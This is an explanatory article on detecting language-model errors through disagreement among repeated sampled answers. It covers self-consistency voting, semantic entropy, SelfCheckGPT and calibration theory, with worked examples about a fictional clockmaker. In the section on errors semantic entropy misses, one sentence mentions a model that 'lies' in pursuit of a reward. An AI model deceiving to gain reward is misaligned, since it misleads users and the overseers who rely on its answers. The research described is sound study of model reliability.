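# Disagreement between a language model's repeated answers as a sign of uncertainty, and how alignment training weakens it

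## Why would a model's disagreement with itself show that it is unsure?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. These programs usually pick their words partly at random, so asking the same question several times in fresh conversations can produce different answers. Researchers use that variation as a warning sign. If the answers differ in meaning, the model probably lacks the fact it needs, and the user has reason to check. The method doesn't require access to the model's inner workings or an outside source to compare with. Its one serious weakness is that a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

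### From one question to a distribution of answers

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train assistants, calls this autoregression, meaning that each prediction depends on everything that came before it. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

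Most systems let the user or developer adjust how random the draw is. The setting is the temperature, *T*, and it works by dividing every logit *z* before the softmax:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is asked an invented question, "Which town did the clockmaker Edmund Varley come from?", and the right answer is Hull. When the model is about to name the town, its logits are 2 for Hull, 1 for York and 0 for Leeds, with everything else too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, Hull gets about 67%, York 24% and Leeds 9%. Halving the temperature raises Hull to 87%, while doubling it to 2 lowers Hull to 51% and raises York to 31% and Leeds to 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and the model returns the same text each time, at least in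 principle. At very high temperatures, all tokens become about equally likely.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that changing the temperature never changes the order of the options. It also argues that a higher temperature doesn't always make a model's texts more diverse, contrary to common belief. A higher temperature does spread out a single choice among fixed options, but a text is a long chain of choices, each of which alters the next, so its diversity may not increase.

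One more step leads from tokens to answers. "Hull", "He came from Hull" and "Varley was a Hull man" are different strings with the same meaning, and the model's probability for Hull is spread over all of them. What matters is the total:

$$P(\text{Hull} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{y \text{ meaning Hull}} p(y \mid \text{question})$$

The answer distribution is the set of these totals, one for each distinct answer. Nobody can list every possible wording and add up the probabilities, but the distribution can be estimated by sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put the same question to a model repeatedly at a temperature of 1, had another language model reduce each reply to a short answer, and counted how often each answer appeared. They used the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence in it. This estimate is rough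 when there are few samples. With ten samples, it can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. Self-consistency voting and semantic entropy, the two best-known methods in this area, both turn such counts into a score.

### Base models and post-training

The shape of the answer distribution depends on how the developer trained the model. The model first learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which does not behave much like an assistant. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. Everything the developer does after this first phase is called post-training.

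Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model trains on prompts paired with good replies. It still learns by predicting the next token, but the loss is computed only on the reply's tokens. This teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing the text of the question.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using judgments of whole replies. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

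Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting probabilities.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using automatic checks instead of preferences. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. RLVR is the main part of training "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer.

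Developers combine these stages in different ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies Olmo 3, a small open model. The model's reasoning version went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked examples, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs of replies, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts.

### What makes a confidence score good

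One of several confidence scores is the share of a model's repeated answers that match its most common answer. Another is a number the model writes about itself, such as "I am 80% sure." How useful such a score is depends on two separate properties.

The first is calibration. A score has it when the numbers mean what they appear to mean: of the answers held with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

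$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* the number overall. Zero is best.

The second property is discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that every right answer scores above every wrong one.

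A score can have either property without the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right, and compare two ways of assigning confidence:

| Score | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 1 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors, a problem that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about. The inflated score is poorly calibrated, since it gives 85% to answers that are all wrong, but it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

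The difference matters most in selective prediction, where a system answers only when its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Its coverage is the fraction of questions it answers. With the inflated score, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the seven right answers and drops the three wrong ones, giving 100% accuracy at 70% coverage. No threshold helps with the flat score, because any threshold keeps either all the answers or none.

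Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The confidence score was token entropy, the average spread of the next-token probabilities within a single answer. Its AUROC was 0.724, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Even with this imperfect ranking, answering only the half of the problems on which the model was most confident raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, cutting the error rate by more than half.

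Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC instead, on the ground that agreement among a few samples isn't a true probability. For the narrower question of whether disagreement can flag errors, discrimination has to come first, because a developer can often rescale scores that are too high, but rescaling can't separate two answers with the same score.

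### When agreement means knowledge, and when it does not

Return to the clockmaker from Hull, and suppose that three different models each answer the question ten times.

| Case | Ten sampled answers | Share of top answer | Top answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing and right | Hull ×10 | 100% | Yes |
| Scattered | York ×3, Hull ×2, Leeds ×2, Derby, Bath, Ripon | 30% | No |
| Agreeing and wrong | York ×10 | 100% | No |

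The first two rows illustrate the intuition behind the method. Here, a model "knows" a fact if training has put most of the probability on one answer, so that repeated draws keep returning it. If training hasn't concentrated the probability in this way, the model still writes a fluent answer naming some town, but it draws from the towns that seem plausible, so its answers vary.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a real example of the second row. They asked a leading open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong (the true date is in autumn), and a reader who saw only one of them would have had no hint that the model was guessing.

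*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) provides broader evidence that the pattern holds on average. It reports 8,000 runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps. When repeated runs of a task followed at most two different sequences of steps, 82–87% of the results were correct, depending on the model. When they followed four or more, 41–65% were correct. Much of that gap reflects difficulty, though, because easy tasks produce results that are both consistent and correct. On the hardest tasks, the relation reversed. Of 61 cases in which a model was consistent on a hard task, the scoring marked 52 as wrong, and most, though not all, of those were true cases of a repeated wrong answer.

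Those cases belong in the third row of the table. In this report, they are called consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that a model gives in all or nearly all samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict version of this definition, under which the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples must all mean the same thing and be wrong. A score based only on how the samples are spread cannot distinguish such an error from knowledge, because ten answers of "Hull" have the same spread as ten answers of "York".

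A model might repeat the same wrong answer because, for example, a much-copied web page places Varley's workshop in York and the training text contains the copies. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists several such causes: a memorized shortcut, a shared misconception, or a preference for an option because of its position in a multiple-choice list. The benchmark TruthfulQA collects questions that people often get wrong, and models learn these popular errors from their training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the spread of five sampled answers to each TruthfulQA question. Wrong answers were slightly more scattered than right ones, but the spread distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.58.

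Drawing more samples does not solve this. If a model puts 99% of its probability on York, there is about a 90% chance that ten draws will all be York, and a thousand draws will only give a more precise estimate of that 99%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that resampling can reduce error that varies from sample to sample, but not error that all the samples share.

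Treating agreement as a sign that an answer is right assumes that wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and always repeats itself on those 70. If it also repeats itself on 3 of the 30 it gets wrong, then 73 questions have unanimous answers, and 96% of those answers are right. If it repeats itself on 20 of the 30, its overall accuracy is the same, but only 78% of its unanimous answers are right. If it repeats itself on all 30, the figure falls to 70%, which is the model's overall accuracy, so agreement no longer helps to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

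Disagreement can also mislead. A question may have several good answers ("Name a town in Yorkshire"), so varied replies to it aren't evidence that the model doesn't know. *SAC3* (2023), an early paper on detecting invented facts, describes ChatGPT giving a correct answer first and then several incorrect ones when sampled at a higher temperature, so a consistency check would have flagged a true statement. These false alarms waste time, but they are less dangerous than consistent errors, which pass the check and so appear reliable to the user.

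Training partly determines how often a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models gave short answers, the share of samples with the most common answer closely matched the chance that it was right, and that post-training with reinforcement learning tended to break this match. Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike, whether they are right or wrong. A model that would have named six different towns in response to a question can, after post-training, answer "York" ten times.

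## How do self-consistency voting and semantic entropy turn samples into a score?

Every method here begins by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the replies. Deciding whether two replies agree is the difficult part. A simple program can check whether two answers to a mathematics problem end in the same number. But two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and two biographies of the same person can agree on some facts and conflict on others. Self-consistency voting suits short, fixed answers, semantic entropy suits sentences, and SelfCheckGPT suits longer passages.

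### Voting over chains of reasoning

Self-consistency began as a way to get more answers right, and its use as a confidence score was a by-product. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers usually combined this with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces a single chain of reasoning. One slip in that chain can spoil the answer. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains instead, and then proceeded as follows:

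1. Extract the final answer *a<sub>i</sub>* from each of the *m* replies, using a program that looks for the words "The answer is".
2. Ignore the reasoning and count how often each answer occurs.
3. Return the most frequent answer, *â*. Its share of the votes can serve as the confidence score.

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad \mathrm{conf} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

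One example in the self-consistency paper asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Voting works when correct chains reach the same answer, as these two did, while faulty chains reach different wrong ones.

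On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. A 20-billion-parameter model rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the model's average probability for the tokens in that chain. PaLM's accuracy was then 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains. Comparing the chains' answers therefore gave information missing from their individual probabilities.

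On GSM8K, winning answers with a higher vote share were also right more often. Wang and colleagues suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model is uncertain. They showed a correlation but didn't measure how well the share separates right answers from wrong ones, so the paper is better evidence for voting than for using the share as a confidence score. Voting also depends on variety among the chains. Beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial texts, produces more similar chains, and voting over them worked less well than voting over random samples.

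### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

A biography may contain ten sound facts and two invented ones, and a single score for the whole text wouldn't show which are which. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore scores each sentence separately. GPT-3 first wrote a passage at a temperature of 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate variant, a language model judges whether each new passage supports a given sentence from the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all 20 passages. If the answer is "no" for 17 passages and "yes" for three when the model checks the claim that the clockmaker Varley trained in London, that sentence scores 0.85 and probably needs checking.

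Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways to compare the texts. The best of these used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The method that needed the least computation counted words across the samples and scored each sentence by its rarest word. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, uses a similar word count but counts words with nearly the same meaning together.

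The test set had 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found 73% at least partly inaccurate. Manakul and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what share of flagged sentences are wrong and what share of wrong sentences get flagged. Unlike AUROC's, its chance level equals the share of wrong sentences, here 73 out of 100. GPT-3's token probabilities scored 83 to 88, the NLI variant 92.5 and the question-asking variant 93.4.

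In a harder test, the task was to find the seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented. The best variant scored 53, compared with 30 for chance. When Manakul and colleagues gave the checker a real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the samples, the score rose to 65 on this test but barely changed on the easier one. Repeated samples were therefore a good substitute for a reference text when most of a passage was invented, but a weaker one when a passage had isolated errors among true statements.

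### Semantic entropy, step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. If every wording of a reply counts as a separate outcome, entropy reflects variety of wording as well as doubt about the answer. Semantic entropy groups replies by meaning and measures the entropy of the meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the difference with the capital of France. Suppose a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three separate answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Combining the two that mean Paris gives a semantic entropy of 0.33, which better describes a model that is nearly sure.

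The calculation has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw several answers to the question. Ten is typical.
2. **Group.** Put two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If it matches none of them, it starts a new group.
3. **Sum.** Add up the probability in each group *c* to get *p(c)*.
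4. **Compute the entropy** of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The entailment check has to include the question, because an answer like "Hull" isn't a statement and entails nothing by itself. As a reply to "Which town did Edmund Varley come from?", it means the same as "Varley came from Hull".

The simplest way to carry out the third step is to count. If ten answers about Varley split into six for Hull, three for York and one for Leeds, the groups have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

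$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The score is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If all ten answers mean Hull, the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0, however much their wording varies. The table compares this score with the vote share for several ways ten answers can split.

| Split of ten answers | Vote share | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
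| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

The third and fourth rows have the same vote share but different entropies, because the vote share doesn't reflect how the minority answers are distributed. Entropy is lower when the answers other than Hull are spread over a few towns than when nearly every one is a different town.

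*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) calls the counting version discrete semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the answers. The paper's main version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers, so this version takes the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, adds these means within each group, and divides by the total so that the groups sum to 1. Suppose three samples are "Hull" with a mean of 0.5, "He came from Hull" with 0.1 and "York" with 0.2. Hull gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, York gets 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. Counting would give Hull two of the three votes, and the entropy would be 0.64.

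The 2024 *Nature* paper weights each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. The 2023 paper took the plain average of −ln *p(c)* over the groups found, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the plain average is 1.34, while the weighted average is 0.90. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticized the 2023 method for lacking a proper theoretical grounding and derived semantic entropy from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classification.

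### How well the scores found errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT base models of up to 30 billion parameters on two sets of about 8,000 questions each. TriviaQA asks for facts from memory, while CoQA supplies a paragraph that contains the answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model answered wrongly and 1.9 when it answered correctly. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so most of the signal there came from the number of meanings. On CoQA, the count did clearly worse than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.66.

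Farquhar and colleagues moved to post-trained models, using chat and instruction-following versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and simple mathematics. For each question, they computed the entropy from ten samples drawn at a temperature of 1. They also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong. They removed any supporting passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

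Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, after showing it the other samples and some solved examples, gave 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations gave 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. Semantic entropy needed no labelled training examples. The counting version performed about as well as the version with token probabilities, so the method could be used with commercial models that returned only text.

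For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. Resampling whole sentences didn't work, because a new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described a career. Instead, they split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. They included the original claim among the answers to each question, calculated the semantic entropy, and averaged it over the six questions to score the claim. This method detected the 45 false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

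Later results are more mixed. In *CoE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.69 on 200 TriviaQA questions with newer instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged semantic entropy over two or three models, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and 200 questions is a small test.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with five samples per question, right answers had slightly higher semantic entropy than wrong ones, the reverse of what the score is meant to show. A self-consistency score based on the overlap of claims between replies still worked, but weakly, with an AUROC of 0.638. Cherif attributes the reversal to the models converging on common misconceptions when wrong but framing correct answers in varied ways. Shared misconceptions would produce consistent errors, but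 the varied framing suggests that the grouping step failed, because different framings of one correct answer should fall into one group. The study was a single run with 50 questions per subject area, which is too little to show that semantic entropy generally reverses in small models.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had better results with models of similar size or smaller. On multiple-choice and yes/no questions, the models' token entropy was close to zero whether they were right or wrong. For one question whose answer was B, a half-billion-parameter model chose D with near-zero token entropy, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.33 nats. Mudgal used such disagreement to decide when to pass a question to a larger model, and the best pairing gained 26 percentage points of accuracy on average. The exception was Gemma3-1B, which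 gave the same wrong answers each time, so the entropy stayed near zero and did not trigger the handover. These tests were also small, with 20 to 50 questions per combination.

### The errors that semantic entropy leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only some false answers, which they call confabulations. These are wrong and also arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. In their example, a model given an identical prompt about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

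The paper separates these cases from three others that look the same to a user: a model that is consistently wrong because its training data contained a misconception, a model that "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. It says the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that it won't catch an LLM's consistent mistakes.

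The test behind the AUROC of 0.790 counted every wrong answer, including errors the method isn't meant to detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also infer from it that confabulations made up a large part of the errors. That inference is reasonable for the models they tested, but it depends on the mix of errors. If further training removes arbitrary errors faster than systematic ones, semantic entropy will detect a smaller share of those that remain.

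### Cost, grouping errors and small samples

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Sampling forty chains of reasoning takes correspondingly more, although Wang and colleagues found that five or ten usually brought most of the gain in accuracy. Mudgal's system used about 640 tokens per question, including the larger model's work, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. Longer texts take more computation to check. A typical SelfCheckGPT passage has eight sentences, so comparing each with 20 samples takes 160 calls to the checking model. The biography method requires 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 per biography.

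Grouping the answers takes less computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each checked in both directions, but comparing each answer with only one member of every group usually avoids most of these checks. Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the model that wrote the answers. Yarin Gal, the *Nature* paper's senior author, said the total computation is worth it where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes his group's later "semantic entropy probes", which reduce the computation by estimating the uncertainty from a model's internal activations instead of from repeated answers.

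The method can also group answers wrongly without anyone noticing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their program's judgments by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, but those answers were short. Two-way entailment is a strict test for longer answers. "Varley came from Hull and trained in London" entails "Varley came from Hull", but not the reverse, so the two land in separate groups. In a real case from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program separated them and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. If ten equivalent answers are split seven to three, the entropy is 0.61 instead of 0. The opposite mistake, merging answers that differ in an important detail, hides real disagreement.

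Small samples push the score down. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.95 and another with 0.05. The true entropy is 0.20 nats. The chance that five samples all give the main answer is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so 77% of the time the measured entropy is exactly 0. In nearly all other cases the samples split four to one, which gives 0.50. Five samples can never return the true value of 0.20, and the average over many repetitions is only 0.12. With ten samples, the chance of seeing no disagreement is still 60%. A score of zero from a few samples therefore can't distinguish a model that never gives another answer from one that does so one time in twenty.

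McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on real questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They took the entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that the counting version with ten samples was too low on average. Using token probabilities did not remove the bias, because they are available only for answers that have been sampled. If the frequencies of meanings fall off in a commonly assumed way, ten samples are expected to miss at least one meaning whenever more than four are possible.

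Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. With *n* samples, *k* observed meanings and *f*<sub>1</sub> meanings seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

$$\widehat{|S|} = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

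In the 6/3/1 split, one meaning appeared once, so the estimate is 30/9, or about 3.3 meanings. In the 6/1/1/1/1 split, four meanings appeared once, so the estimate is 50/6, or about 8.3. A related correction lowers the observed probabilities to leave room for unseen meanings, which raises the entropy of the 6/3/1 split from 0.90 to about 1.06. McCabe and colleagues combined the Good-Turing estimate with one based on how strongly the answers entail each other. Across five instruction-tuned models and four sets of questions, the combined estimate was always closer to the 100-sample value than plain counting. On biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error by more than half for every model.

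They also found that the estimated number of meanings alone was better overall at ranking wrong answers than semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues had found that entropy worked better than a plain count, but a plain count, unlike the estimate, leaves out meanings that didn't appear in the samples. A developer who only wants to flag doubtful answers may just need to estimate how many different things the model might say.

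The Good-Turing correction cannot help when all the samples agree. In that case, no meaning appears exactly once, so the formula estimates that there is only one meaning and the corrected entropy stays at 0.

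## When does the spread of a model's answers match its chance of being right?

If seven of ten sampled answers to the question about the clockmaker name Hull, Hull does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being right. Voting and semantic entropy rely only on the assumption that answers which vary more are wrong more often, so they don't justify reading the share as a probability. Whether a user can read it that way depends on how the developer trained the model and how the model arrives at its answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model's answer shares should match its accuracy, even though its training dealt only with tokens, not meanings.

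### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues start with a function *B* that sorts every possible reply into classes of equivalent answers. In practice, *B* is a text-matching program or a second language model. The semantic confidence is the probability of the most common meaning:

$$c(x) = \max_k \Pr_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[B_x(z) = k\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* a sampled reply and *k* a meaning. Semantic confidence is the vote share that self-consistency would give with unlimited samples. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, at every level of semantic confidence, that confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

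Semantic calibration is defined by the accuracy of the most common answer, but a user who asks only once may get a different one. When a calibrated model has 70% confidence, a single reply gives the most common answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so the reply is both the most common answer and right 49% of the time. The reply can also be right when the most common answer is wrong, which adds at most 9 percentage points (30% of 30%). Even with perfect semantic calibration, then, one reply has a 49–58% chance of being right.

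### Why training on tokens should produce calibrated meanings

In pretraining, the loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on 100 questions, but its top answer is right on only 60 of them, a simple reweighting would lower its loss. Multiplying the probability of every reply with the top meaning by 6/7, and of every other reply by 4/3, would reduce the top meaning's probability to 60% while keeping the relative probabilities of the replies within each of these two groups the same.

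Lowering the top answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the loss by ln(7/6), or 0.154 nats, on each of the 60 questions where that answer was right. On each of the other 40, the loss falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288 nats. The increases total about 9.2 nats and the decreases about 11.5, so the loss over all 100 questions falls by about 2.3 nats. Had the top answer been right on 70 questions, the same change would have increased the loss. Training that works well should already have made adjustments this simple, and a model is calibrated when no such adjustment would lower its loss further.

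There is a complication. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to shift probability away from Hull before it has written an answer. Lowering the probability of the token "Hull" is easy enough, but a reply can also begin with "He", as in "He came from Hull" or "He came from York". The right adjustment depends on *g*, the probability that a reply will end up with the top meaning if it continues with a given token. In the example, the model has to multiply each token's probability by a factor proportional to

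$$1 - 0.36\,g$$

and then rescale the results to add up to 1. For "Hull", *g* is 1 and the probability falls to 6/7 of its old value. For "York", *g* is 0 and the probability rises by a third. If "He" leaves the chance of Hull at 70%, its probability stays the same. The model doesn't need to know where the clockmaker really came from in order to do this. It only has to predict its own answer before writing it, which is plausible for a trivia question and much less so for a long calculation.

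### Which steps have a proof

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence if and only if it is locally loss-optimal, meaning that no adjustment in a particular family would lower its expected loss. Each adjustment multiplies the odds of the top meaning by *e<sup>τ</sup>*, where *τ* can be any number from −1 to 1 and can differ for each level of confidence. For example, lowering a confidence of 70% to 60% requires *τ* = −0.44.

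The proof looks at how the loss begins to change when the adjustment is very small. If ε is the size of the adjustment, the slope at ε = 0 is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{loss}}{d\varepsilon} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tau(c)\,\big(c - \mathbb{1}[\text{top answer is right}]\big)\Big]$$

For the 100 questions above, the bracket averages 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so a negative *τ* lowers the loss. The slope is zero for every choice of *τ* only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. The loss is also convex along the adjustment, so a point with zero slope is a minimum. The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping answers. A more general version shows that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

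Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that a trained base model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn. An earlier theorem partly supports this assumption. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the network with the lowest loss among somewhat larger ones has little to gain from those adjustments. The assumption is also plausible because developers monitor a language model's loss on text held out from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy even as the held-out loss gets worse, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

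The step from predicting one's own answer to making the adjustment is also only partly supported. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities if it receives the values of *g*. The network could therefore represent the adjustment, but the proof doesn't establish that training would produce it.

Finally, the theory assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. Language models aren't pretrained only on trivia, so the argument relies on the pretraining text being broad enough to include text similar to the test questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception, where a model can match its training text closely and still be confident in a common misconception.

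### Base models, post-trained models and chains of thought

The theory predicts that the spread of answers will match the chance of being right for base models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction when training uses something other than log loss or when the model reasons before it answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems).

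Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought. The models answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The temperature matters because the argument is about the probabilities that training produced, which any other setting would change. The measure was a smoothed ECE, which avoids hard boundaries between bins.

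| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

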